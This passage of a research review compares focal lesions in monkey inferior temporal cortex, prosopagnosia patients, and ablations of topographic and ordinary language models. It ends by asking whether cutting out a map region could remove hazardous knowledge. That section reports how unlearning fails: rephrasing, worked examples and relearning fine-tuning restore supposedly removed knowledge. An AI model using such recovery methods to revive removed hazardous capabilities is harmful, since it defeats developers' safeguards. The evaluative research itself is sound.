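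Differences in difficulty don't explain the pattern. After Rajalingham and DiCarlo divided the losses by the difficulty of each pairing, the remaining pattern was just as uneven and had almost no correlation with difficulty (r = 0.06). Averaged over all the sites, the losses were fairly even across pairings, except for "plane or bear".

Rajalingham and DiCarlo then compared the losses at 62 pairs of sites. For sites less than 1 mm apart, the patterns of loss correlated at 0.92 after adjustment for noise, so injections that close together had nearly the same effect. The similarity fell steadily with distance, which explained about 36% of the variation in similarity.

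This is close to the moving-lesion test for distinguishing patches from gradients, but the drug spreads too far for a clear answer. Two silenced volumes overlap whenever their centres are less than 2.5 mm apart, which makes their effects similar even if neighbouring neurons have unrelated tuning. Rajalingham and DiCarlo checked this against earlier recordings from the same part of the cortex and concluded that the drug's spread and the similar tuning of neighbouring neurons both contributed to the similarity in effects.

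### Strong responses did not predict the losses

At 11 of the sites, Rajalingham and DiCarlo had recorded nearby neurons before the injection, so they could test what predicts a deficit. They made one kind of prediction by assuming that a site matters most for the objects that excite it most, and another by assuming that it matters most for the pairs of objects its activity distinguishes best.

Suppose the neurons at a site fire 50 times a second for chairs, 50 for dogs and 20 for planes. If the effect of silencing the site depends on response strength, distinguishing chairs from dogs should suffer most, because both objects excite the site strongly. If the effect depends on how much the site's responses differ between objects, distinguishing chairs from dogs should be unaffected, because the site responds equally to both, and the damage should appear in distinguishing either one from planes.

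Discriminability significantly predicted the losses, but response strength did not. Rajalingham and DiCarlo tuned how near a recording had to be to count as local, which makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are, but models based on response strength still failed with the same tuning. Recordings from the most distant inactivation site did not predict the losses.

This is a reason for caution about localizers, which find regions by their average responses. It also fits a result from Topo-Omni, where suppressing the body region had little effect on recognising faces, even though the region responds strongly to them. In the non-topographic AlexNet, by contrast, the face units' average activity for a category predicted how much accuracy the category lost (r = −0.61). The tasks may explain the difference. AlexNet had to pick one category out of 1,000, and a strong signal for that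 category helps distinguish it from most of the others. The monkeys only had to tell two objects apart, and activity that both objects produce equally doesn't help with that.

### Why temporary silencing is the better comparison

Permanent damage to the same tissue has had surprisingly mild effects. Rajalingham and DiCarlo cite an experiment in which removing the front part of the inferior temporal cortex on both sides reduced monkeys' ability to categorise objects by only 10% to 15%. They suggest that other visual areas may take over after surgery, and that some older tests were too easy to reveal the damage.

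A drug that acts for one session gives the brain little time to reorganise, so it resembles a network lesion more closely than surgery or a stroke does. But the rest of the monkey's brain can still respond while the drug acts, for example by relying more on the other hemisphere.

### Can a TDANN reproduce the results?

In an early comparison, *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) used ten topographic networks built from AlexNet, with the units of the first fully connected layer arranged on a sheet. The researchers zeroed contiguous patches of various sizes at many random positions and measured how large and how uneven the resulting deficits were. The networks reproduced the monkeys' relationship between deficit size and unevenness only "slightly better" than networks whose units had random positions.

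Rajalingham and colleagues also based the networks' spatial loss on brain data. They measured how the similarity between neurons falls with distance in other monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, then trained the networks to match that profile. A network trained this way should show similar effects at neighbouring lesion sites.

Schrimpf and colleagues later tested a TDANN on a wider range of experiments. Their "perturbation modules" convert the details of an intervention, such as the amount of muscimol, into a change in activity at each distance from the site. They set these modules using only measurements of how neurons react to the intervention, and did not adjust anything to fit the animals' behaviour. The model then had to reproduce the main finding of each experiment:

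| Intervention in monkeys | Task |
|---|---|
| Muscimol | Judging whether a face is male or female |
| Suppression with light | Judging whether a face is male or female |
| Muscimol (Rajalingham and DiCarlo) | Telling objects apart |
| Electrical stimulation | Telling faces from other images |
| Electrical stimulation | Telling individual faces apart |

The TDANN succeeded on all five, while a random layout succeeded on one. This is good evidence that the layout matters for predicting the effects of local interventions. It is weaker evidence that the spatial loss made the functions more separable, because a patch on a random layout is a random sample of units.

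Each comparison was also pass or fail, so a model could pass by correctly predicting that muscimol harms some discriminations more than others, yet be badly wrong about which ones or by how much. Schrimpf and colleagues claim agreement only for images on the side of the visual field opposite the intervention, so the claimed match doesn't include the weaker loss on the same side.

### Choosing where to stimulate

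The stimulation experiments in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* are a harder test because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the behavioural data.

Mehrer and colleagues trained 43 TDANNs and used an implanted grid of electrodes to record each monkey's neural responses to 4,000 generated images. They kept the network that best predicted these responses, then moved a simulated grid around the network's sheet until the responses at its 64 sites best matched those at the real electrodes. Because this procedure used only neural recordings, it could not inflate the later agreement with the animals' choices.

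Each test used seven images that changed gradually from one extreme to the other along the dimension a site was tuned to. The monkey judged which extreme each image resembled, with and without stimulation. Mehrer and colleagues measured the change in the area under the curve of the monkey's choices, so a positive number means stimulation moved the choices in the intended direction.

In the first experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the observed shifts at r = 0.53 across both monkeys, which means they explained about 28% of the variation. In the second experiment, they explained almost none. The model also predicted the size of the effect poorly. According to the published version, it tends to overestimate the effect. The chart plots the predicted shifts on a scale from 0.4 to 1.4 and the observed shifts on one from −0.4 to 0.6.

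The overestimate may arise because the TDANN has only the units on its sheet, whereas a monkey can also use the other hemisphere and areas the model leaves out. If so, a lesion on the sheet would also tend to look more damaging than the same lesion in a brain. The simulated current may also have been too strong.

Mehrer and colleagues did not have enough time with the animals to stimulate randomly chosen sites paired with randomly chosen images. Without that baseline, the experiments show a link between the model's predictions and behaviour, but not how much better the model is than random selection.

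In a control added to the published version, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without the spatial loss predicted the neural recordings for one monkey about as well as the TDANN did. The map therefore gave the network's responses positions without making them noticeably more like the brain's.

### Patients who cannot recognise faces

Prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise faces, is the classic human example of a localized deficit. Cohen, Soussand and colleagues (2019), in *Looking beyond the face area*, collected 44 published cases caused by a focal lesion. Only 29 of the lesions touched the right fusiform face area, the region textbooks link to the disorder.

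These 15 cases count against localization in the fusiform face area alone, but the true number may be smaller. Cohen and colleagues traced 32 of the 44 lesions from slices printed in the original articles, so a lesion could have reached the face area in an unprinted slice. They also placed the area at its average position across many studies, although its exact position varies from person to person.

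The sample also can't show how often damage to the fusiform face area causes prosopagnosia, because it includes only people with prosopagnosia. It leaves out anyone who lost part of that area and still recognised faces.

Cohen and colleagues then used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at each lesion's location. All 44 locations were connected in this sense to the right fusiform face area, and their connections to it were significantly stronger than those of lesions from 135 other stroke patients or 155 lesions that had caused other symptoms. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the connected regions may each do a different part of recognizing faces, that damage to one of them may disrupt the face area from a distance, or both.

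This technique, lesion network mapping, has become controversial. The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that it eventually produces nearly the same map for any condition. Shan Siddiqi, who has used it in more than 30 papers, once worried about how alike the maps looked but became convinced that the results were real. The comparison with other patients' lesions partly protects Cohen and colleagues' finding from this criticism, and the count of 15 lesions outside the face area doesn't depend on the technique.

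Both explanations have counterparts in an artificial network. A lesion upstream of a face region can abolish face recognition by cutting off the region's input, even though the region itself is intact. Lesions at several sites would then destroy the same capability, but the selectivity map would show only one of those sites.

### Selectivity can survive when recognition does not

In a rare case, researchers scanned Patient S.P.'s brain before and after a medically necessary operation to remove part of the right occipital cortex. The removed tissue included the occipital face area, which many theories treat as the entrance to the face-processing network. According to *The face-processing network Is resilient to focal resection of human visual cortex*, the face-selective regions further along the network kept their positions and selectivity one month and eight months after the operation. The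 researchers concluded that visual information must reach those regions by more than one route.

The surgery did affect regions away from the surgical site. The face-selective regions on the underside of the brain no longer represented the visual field normally, although the upper ones still did. A localizer alone would not have detected this change, because it measures only whether a region is still face-selective.

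A person can also have a stable face region and still be unable to recognise faces. Dricot, Sorger and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for Individual Face Discrimination in Non-Face Selective Areas*, studied Patient PS, whose right-hemisphere lesion also destroyed the occipital face area but spared the fusiform face area. PS has prosopagnosia, so recognition can fail even when a later face region survives. The two patients' lesions differed in other ways, so comparing them can't settle what the occipital face area does.

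Dricot and colleagues also found signs that part of PS's lateral occipital complex, which is associated with objects and not classed as face-selective, still distinguished individual faces. It responded more to a series of different faces than to one face repeated, as it did in people without brain damage. This resembles the ITN, where every patch of the sheet held some information about faces.

Patients who had brain surgery as children show a similar gap between selectivity and performance. *Functional resilience of the neural visual recognition system post-pediatric occipitotemporal resection* compares controls with nine patients who had lost visual cortex on one side. The patients' other hemisphere showed normal category selectivity, yet they were less accurate at recognising faces and objects. With only nine patients, the study could have missed a small difference in selectivity.

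Clean deficits also seem to be rare. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* (Rice, Kerry and colleagues, 2021) reports this in 64 patients with damage to this part of the brain, and notes that much of the evidence for separate face and word systems comes from single cases. Natural lesions are often large and irregular, so they would usually damage several functions even if each had its own region. Mixed deficits in patients are therefore weaker evidence of overlap than the results of the ITN's selectivity-ordered lesions.

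### How far the match extends

The monkey experiments suggest that topographic vision models can roughly predict what a local intervention in the inferior temporal cortex will do. The models are better at ranking sites and predicting the kind of effect than at predicting its size. The evidence doesn't favour any one way of building the map, because almost any smooth arrangement would produce partial losses that change gradually with position. Nobody has yet simulated the muscimol experiment in the ITN, the All-TNN and a TDANN using the same images and tasks, which could help distinguish between the models.

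Agreement between a TDANN and a monkey is very weak evidence about how a network built for another purpose would respond to lesions. Several features that shape the monkey's deficits, including the second hemisphere and the spread of the drug, have no equivalent in such a network. Its training data and spatial loss determine which functions are adjacent, and its redundancy determines how much a lesion impairs performance. Two networks with equally smooth maps could therefore respond differently to lesions of the same disc.

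The finding about discriminability is easier to carry over to networks, because testing it doesn't require a comparison with brains. Before silencing a patch, the experimenter can train a simple classifier on the patch's activity for each pair of categories and rank the pairs by how well the classifier separates them. If the lesion does the most damage to the pairs that were easiest to separate, this ranking could help predict collateral damage that a localizer would miss.

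## Has the test been run on topographic language models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that lesions a cluster in a topographic language model. These models develop clusters that researchers could silence, but published studies map the clusters without testing what depends on them. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary language models, where researchers have silenced scattered units, attention heads and parts of weight matrices. The damage depends on which parts they silence, but it is rarely limited to one ability.

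### Clusters in TopoLM and Topoformer

Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM the verbs and nouns from a brain-imaging experiment and measured how much more strongly each unit responded to one class than to the other. Units that preferred verbs and units that preferred nouns formed separate patches. To measure the clustering, the researchers used the standard form of Moran's I:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

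Here xᵢ is unit i's preference, x̄ is the average preference and N is the number of units. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j touch, even at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. Scores here run from about 0 (scattered) to 1 (strongly clustered).

TopoLM scored 0.48 and its non-topographic control 0.11. When the researchers blurred the models' activity to imitate a brain scanner before computing the preferences, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60, against 0.96 for the human data. A lesion acts on individual units, not on blurred activity, so 0.48 is the relevant score. A disc centred on a verb patch would probably include quite a few units that prefer nouns or have no preference.

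The clustering also depends on how concrete the words are. The verb–noun map scored 0.80 with concrete words such as "knit" and "rice", but only 0.23 with abstract words such as "heal" and "clue". The control scored about the same with both (0.11 and 0.12). Concrete verbs and nouns are therefore the best lesion targets in TopoLM, and abstract ones are a natural comparison.

TopoLM's sentence-selective clusters are harder to test by lesioning. Most of them resembled one another in how they responded to sentences, scrambled words and sentences built from made-up words, so if one is lesioned, others may be able to perform its function.

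Binhuraib and colleagues used eight sets of 76 sentences to look for clusters in Topoformer. They found strong clusters for broad differences in meaning (animate or inanimate, concrete or abstract, visual or motor) but only weak ones for grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The weak result may be partly due to the method, because the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences often differ in a single word, and averaging each unit's activity over the whole sentence dilutes that difference.

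Topoformer's map is clearest in the queries and keys and weakest in the values, which carry the information that attention passes on. Silencing a patch of keys would therefore change which words the model attends to, but might leave its information about those words intact.

A map can be smooth and still be a poor target for lesioning. When Rathi and colleagues ran the verb–noun comparison on Topoformer, the map scored 0.66 for smoothness without blurring, higher than TopoLM's, but only about 11% of the units had a statistically significant preference, so a disc on that map would have no clear function.

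### Clusters in TopoNets and Topo-Omni

Deb and colleagues found clusters in a language TopoNet that differ in how far back they use context, instead of in meaning. They swapped words at various distances and measured how much each unit's response changed. The influence of earlier words faded quickly in some clusters and reached much further back in others, while a third group fit neither pattern. Silencing a long-range cluster might impair the use of distant context on every topic, a different kind of capability from knowledge of verbs.

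Topo-Omni has the clusters closest to what people usually mean by a capability. AlKhamissi and colleagues fed text directly into its language module and found units selective for language, for arithmetic and for reasoning about beliefs. The last column of the table is calculated from d′, assuming that responses are bell-shaped with equal spread and that the reported d′ is typical of a unit in the cluster.

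| Cluster | Preferred text | Comparison text | Units | d′ | Chance that a comparison item excites a unit more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Made-up words | 622 | 1.39 | 16% |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step sums | Questions about beliefs and photographs | 586 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Beliefs | Questions about false beliefs | Questions about outdated photographs | 598 | 0.15 | 46% |

The belief units barely distinguish the two kinds of question. The comparison is demanding, because both kinds require reasoning about a description that no longer matches reality, and only one involves a mind. Still, a localizer that separates its conditions this poorly is a weak basis for deciding where to lesion.

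### What researchers have done to these models

All the interventions AlKhamissi and colleagues report in Topo-Omni target visual categories, so the language, arithmetic and belief clusters remain untested. Neither Rathi and colleagues nor Binhuraib and colleagues report lesions. Ranka and colleagues intervened on topographic transformers in 2026, but those were image models.

Deb and colleagues use "lesioning" to mean setting the smallest weights to zero, wherever they are in the network. TopoNets lost less performance from this than their controls did. This tests how well a network tolerates losing its least important connections, and provides little evidence about whether a cluster supports one ability.

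Another of their experiments is more informative about what a focal lesion might do. They shrank the sheets of a small language TopoNet, which removed 80% of the weights in those sheets and 19% of the model's parameters. Strongly topographic versions kept most of their performance, so neighbouring units must be largely interchangeable, at least for general text prediction. Lesioning a disc would remove a unit along with its near-copies, so it could do damage that neither pruning nor shrinking reveals.

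Rathi and colleagues point out that each layer of TopoLM has its own map, so simulated electrical stimulation can't spread from one layer to the next. A disc-shaped lesion in one layer likewise has no natural continuation in the next, because the grid positions are scrambled differently in every layer.

### Silencing language-selective units in ordinary models

The best-known ablation of this kind selects units by their responses, so it doesn't need them to be arranged on a sheet. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They ranked units across all layers by how much more strongly each responded to the sentences, then silenced the top-ranked units in ten models. For comparison, they silenced equal numbers of randomly chosen units, three times per model.

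Each coordinate of each transformer block's output counted as one unit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the intact model wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The model wrote the same thing without a random 1% of its units, but without the top 1% of language units it wrote "of An O of An O of".

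Much smaller lesions, of 0.125% of units (about 164 in the Llama model), also clearly lowered scores on three collections of language tests, while random lesions of that size had minimal effect. Two of the collections, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, test mainly grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding. Within GLUE, scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences. The researchers suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units. Alternatively, the models may not have been far above chance on those tasks, so their scores had less room to fall.

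The random lesion chose 1% of units independently in each of 32 blocks, so it hit about 27% of the 4,096 coordinates at least once (1 − 0.99³²). The effect of lesioning the language units is more striking because this widespread random lesion had so little effect on the model.

But a model that outputs "of An O of" doesn't have a selective deficit, because a model that can't produce words can't write out a sum or answer a question either. The three test collections all measure language, so they can't show whether any other ability survived. The chosen units may be specific to language, or they may be needed for every task and happen to respond strongly to sentences. Silencing random units with similarly large activations would help distinguish these possibilities.

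The results for other abilities were mixed. Silencing the units selected by a localizer for demanding reasoning did significantly more harm than silencing random units in only three of the ten models. Silencing the units selected for social inference (reasoning about what other people think) did so in four. The other models may spread these abilities across many units, or the localizers may have missed the right ones. The ablations are strong evidence that ordinary language models contain a small set of units critical for producing language, but much weaker evidence that they contain a similar set for reasoning.

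### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Several studies from 2026 lesioned language models and looked for symptoms of aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and reduced to short phrases, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that lesioned language models show human-like aphasia. Its lesions target the 2% of components most related to one type of aphasia. When asked "How are you today?", one model with a Broca lesion gave only minimal affirmations, and Wernicke lesions produced repetitive fragments or off-topic statements such as "You are not an AI model." Random 2% lesions left conversation largely coherent. These are illustrative answers to a single prompt, so they are better evidence that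 the choice of components matters than that the models have human-like aphasia.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with attention heads, the parallel units of attention within a layer. Its best method produced the intended type of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings and scrambled text in the other four. Lesioning individual parameters produced the intended type in 25. Silencing 101 heads in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its version of Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", yet the model still confirmed that it knew the story.

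That is closer to a selective deficit than the collapse in the 2025 ablations, since some comprehension remained after fluent speech was lost. The study concludes that language functions can be isolated to "discrete structural circuits". The success rate supports the narrower conclusion that most of the intended deficits can each be produced by removing some set of heads. A different set might produce the same deficit, and the sets for two types of aphasia might share many heads. Showing that the functions have separate locations would require measuring the overlap and checking that each lesion spares what the other destroys.

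Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, chose their lesions by location and then recorded whatever went wrong. They used five models of about a billion parameters from three families. In each layer they damaged one of seven weight matrices, four belonging to attention and three to the feed-forward module:

damaged weights = W ⊙ M

M is a mask of ones and zeros that deletes each weight with probability s, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The severity s was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The damaged models produced 112,426 outputs, and another language model checked each of them for up to 21 symptoms.

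Damage to attention caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses, and damage to the feed-forward module did so in 59.4%. Feed-forward damage more often produced vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage relatively often disturbed fluency and the form of words. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, rising to 8.1 when the researchers deleted whole matrices. The difference recurred in all three families and with a different scoring model, so it is probably real, but it is a difference in the proportions of symptoms rather than a separation of functions.

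The type of problem also depended on the lesion's depth. Early lesions disproportionately caused problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in the later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word form. A sheet like Topo-Omni's, which lays out the layers in order of depth, would show this gradient along one axis even without a spatial loss, so researchers would need the non-topographic control to tell whether the map contributed to it.

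Roll and colleagues also compared the models with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Some lesions resembled some diagnoses more than others, as claims of clinical subtypes would predict, but the overall rate and mixture of symptoms were very different from patients'. Even when a label such as "Broca-like" fits one output, it can therefore be a poor guide to how the model is organised.

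Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the researchers chose which components to damage. Choosing components for their link to a particular deficit resembles a selectivity-ordered lesion and tends to produce a recognisable syndrome. Choosing them by position, as Roll and colleagues did, is closer to a focal lesion and produces mixed symptoms whose proportions vary with location. A weight matrix in one layer is still a very coarse region, so lesioning a cluster on a trained map might well give a cleaner result.

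### Why language may localize less cleanly than faces

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which is available to all later layers. TopoLM arranges each layer's output on a sheet before adding it to the stream. Lesioning one of its 24 sheets therefore removes one contribution and leaves the other 23 sheets intact. In the ITN, by contrast, information could reach the output only through the anterior area.

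Some evidence suggests that this redundancy matters. Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. For example, removing a quarter of the weights from one type of feed-forward matrix caused repetition loops in 41% of responses. Because of this redundancy, a focal lesion confined to one layer of a large topographic model could also cause no detectable symptoms, even if the map were excellent.

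Units may also serve several functions at once. Topoformer's heavily overlapping activity patterns are consistent with this, and Binhuraib and colleagues describe units that represent several concepts as an unsolved problem. A spatial loss can place units with similar overall responses near each other without making any of them specialise. The problem may be smaller in TopoNets, whose sheets cover the hidden units of the feed-forward module. The module applies a nonlinearity to each of these units separately, which somewhat encourages them to learn separate roles during training.

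Selective damage is also harder to detect in a language model than in a vision model. Many photographs contain no faces, so a vision network can lose its face units and still do well on them. But almost every sentence contains nouns, verbs and grammatical agreement, so a lesion that removed only the processing of verbs would lower the score on nearly any language test. It would look like general damage unless the experimenter scored words separately.

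Free writing exaggerates this, because each word the model produces affects the words that follow. Suppose a lesion causes an error on 2% of words. In an answer of 80 words, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%, and one strange word can disrupt the rest of the answer. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two given sentences avoids the problem.

Some abilities also depend on others. A model has to understand the sentences in a story about a mistaken belief before it can reason about what the character believes. Lesioning a language region should therefore impair the belief task, whereas lesioning a belief region could leave language intact. That one-way pattern wouldn't be evidence against a separate belief region. Arithmetic allows a fairer test in both directions, because a sum written in digits needs few words.

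### The missing experiment

TopoLM is the best place to start. Its control model differs from it only in the spatial loss, and based on its maps, a lesion in a concrete-verb patch should affect concrete words but have little or no effect on abstract ones. The next step would be to test arithmetic and beliefs in Topo-Omni, preferably after training its language sheet on text.

| Model | Cluster to silence | Should suffer most | Should survive |
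|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Concrete verbs | Prediction after concrete verbs | Prediction after concrete nouns |
| TopoLM | Concrete nouns | Prediction after concrete nouns | Prediction after concrete verbs |
| Topo-Omni | Language | Choosing the grammatical sentence | Sums in digits |
| Topo-Omni | Arithmetic | Sums in digits | Grammar and belief questions |
| Topo-Omni | Beliefs | False-belief questions | Matched photograph questions |

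The TopoLM tests score the word *after* the verb because the localizer finds units that respond once the model has read a verb and is predicting what comes next. Silencing the verb cluster may therefore harm the prediction of "banana" after "she peeled the" more than the prediction of "peeled" itself. The experimenter should measure both effects, using words that the localizer didn't use.

BLiMP would add tests of grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, including some sets on noun forms and others on verb forms. TopoLM scores 71% overall and chance is 50%, so a lesion could lower the score by only 21 points before it reached chance. On a single set at that level, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, or 13% of the performance above chance. Milder damage would be easier to detect in the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences in a pair.

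Each TopoLM sheet has 784 units. Discs with radii of about 1.6, 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 7 units would cover 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the sheet. The spatial loss applied within squares extending five units in each direction, so the radius-7 disc is larger than the scale at which training enforced smoothness. The main lesions should replace each lesioned unit's activation with its average.

For each size, the experimenter should lesion one layer at a time and then all 24 sheets together, centring each disc on that sheet's peak. The single-layer lesions may have no effect because the residual stream bypasses the damaged layer, while the combined lesion may disrupt everything. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads its lesions across layers and components so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result,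 and compares them with random lesions of the same extent.

The usual control lesions silence discs of the same size elsewhere on the same sheets, an equal number of scattered units, and the most selective units regardless of position. The experimenter should also silence the most selective units in the non-topographic control model. If a category has several patches, the experimenter should silence them one by one and then together.

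Repeating all this on five pairs of separately trained networks is feasible. Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM in five days on four GPUs, so training ten networks would take about 200 GPU-days, and the lesions need no training.

If disc-shaped lesions on the verb patch impair concrete verbs much more than the same lesions elsewhere, the capability has a location on the sheet. A second comparison would lesion units in order of selectivity in both TopoLM and the control until verb processing is equally impaired in both. If TopoLM's other capabilities are then less impaired than the control's, the spatial loss has made verb processing easier to separate from them.

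## Could hazardous knowledge be removed by cutting out a region of a smooth map?

Cutting a region out of the smooth maps that exist now probably could not remove hazardous knowledge. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested a topographic network on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark or cut such knowledge out of one. AlKhamissi and colleagues evaluated Topo-Omni on brain recordings and OmniBench, and Rathi and colleagues evaluated TopoLM on brain recordings and general language tests. The available evidence therefore comes from how these maps form and from attempts to remove knowledge from ordinary language models, and most of it is discouraging.

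### What removal has to achieve

Neuroscientists can learn a lot from a graded deficit, but a developer who wants to release a model without dangerous knowledge of viruses needs a more complete loss. Performance on the target has to fall close to chance, related harmless knowledge has to survive, and the loss has to last through further training. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a similar ideal, in which the model stays unable to show the unwanted behaviour when people try to extract the knowledge or ask in a foreign language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning (further training). It adds that existing methods often fail at this.

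Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote the questions and filtered out sensitive information, so a high score suggests that a model has hazardous knowledge but does not prove that it could help someone cause harm.

A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods of unlearning, which is the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Rephrasing a question or adding five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

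Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If removal works, the weights left behind should not differ predictably from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. With θ for the trained weights, U for the removal procedure and Y for the answer to the question,

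I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They take 785 facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, apply an unlearning method to all of them, retrain the model on 628 and test it on the other 157. The 628 facts don't help the model guess the 157, so if it answers correctly after retraining, the 157 facts were still in its weights.

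recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure. If the questions have four options and the original model scores 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. In that case, an 88% recovery rate means recovering 79% of the performance above chance, so most of the knowledge was only hidden.

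A model can also resist relearning because it is ruined. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 methods on WMDP, using college biology, virology and computer security as the related knowledge that should survive. The table shows results for three of them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Losses are percentages of the original accuracy and are not corrected for chance.

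| Method | Loss on target | Loss on related knowledge | Accuracy regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 28% | 27 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | 30 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | about 1 point at most |

RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text while trying to preserve it on other text. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the target to chance, which implies that the original accuracy was a little under 60%. RMU must have lowered accuracy to about 30%, and relearning then restored it to roughly its original level. Gradient ascent resisted relearning only because the model's performance on general questions had collapsed too.

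Methods also need to be compared at the same level of forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this, because the gain from relearning is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies.

The most demanding standard is a model that never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers had filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker using that much text is teaching the subject afresh, so this test measures how much training it takes to put the knowledge back, while Deeb and Roger's measures whether any is left.

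### Why a map might help

The best argument for a map is that developers don't have to decide before training what counts as hazardous. TopoLM's clusters formed from ordinary text and the spatial loss alone. If a new danger came to light after training, a developer could use a localizer to find the region, then cut it out. This still takes labelled examples, but collecting a few hundred questions is much easier than labelling the 10 billion tokens on which Rathi and colleagues trained even this small model.

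A map might also help a lesion remove hazardous knowledge that the questions used to locate it don't cover, which matters because any list of such questions is incomplete. If related features are close together on the map, a region found with questions about some pathogens might also contain knowledge about others. A selectivity-ordered lesion would include only units that responded to the listed questions. A focal lesion deletes every unit in the region, which is usually a drawback but could be an advantage here. Deeb and Roger's split would test this directly, by locating the region with one set of facts, deleting it and testing the model on the other set.

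Deleting a whole neighbourhood would remove the target units and their near-copies, leaving less for retraining to build on. A region on a map is also easy to inspect.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found clusters without naming a category first. They grouped video clips by content and kept splitting a group for as long as the smaller groups activated the sheet more selectively. The search found Topo-Omni's face network again, along with one for animals and another for natural landscapes. A similar search might turn up an unexpected cluster of hazardous knowledge. But the method doesn't depend on the map, because a separate model judged which clips were alike, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that selectivity from a non-topographic version of Topo-Omni can serve the same purpose.

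### Dangerous biology beside ordinary biology

The spatial loss encourages nearby units to respond similarly, regardless of whether the text is hazardous. A passage on growing a dangerous virus and one on growing a vaccine strain share most of their vocabulary and concepts. They should therefore activate many of the same units, and the units that respond to only one of them should end up close together.

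Separation is even less likely because hazardous text is rare. TopoLM's spatial loss compared units across batches of only 48 passages. Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains dangerous virology. The chance that a batch includes any is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁸, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of batches contain no dangerous virology, so the place on the sheet of a unit that detects it depends on whatever else activates that unit, most likely ordinary virology.

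In ordinary models, hazardous knowledge is closely connected to harmless knowledge of related subjects. RMU, the unlearning method introduced with *The WMDP Benchmark*, lowered accuracy on introductory virology and computer security. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive a model's predictions were to small changes in each weight, before and after unlearning. RMU changed this sensitivity profile by 7.05% for the target text, 6.04% for related text and 0.24% for general text.

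Damage that spreads to closely related subjects but spares distant ones is what one would expect from cutting a region out of a smooth map, though this model's units aren't arranged on a sheet. The evidence is indirect, since a change in sensitivity doesn't show where the knowledge was. Across the 12 methods, the difference between the sensitivity changes for target and related text also did not predict the difference in lost accuracy (r = −0.13).

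Removing a capability completely means cutting the edges of its region, where the cut does the most damage to neighbouring capabilities. In the earlier example of two Gaussian hills, raising the target's loss from 86% to 99% quadrupled its neighbour's. An 86% loss is enough for studying localization but not for removing a hazard, because retraining may be able to restore the rest from the remaining 14%. Dangerous and ordinary biology probably also overlap much more than those hills did.

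### Broad clusters and many layers

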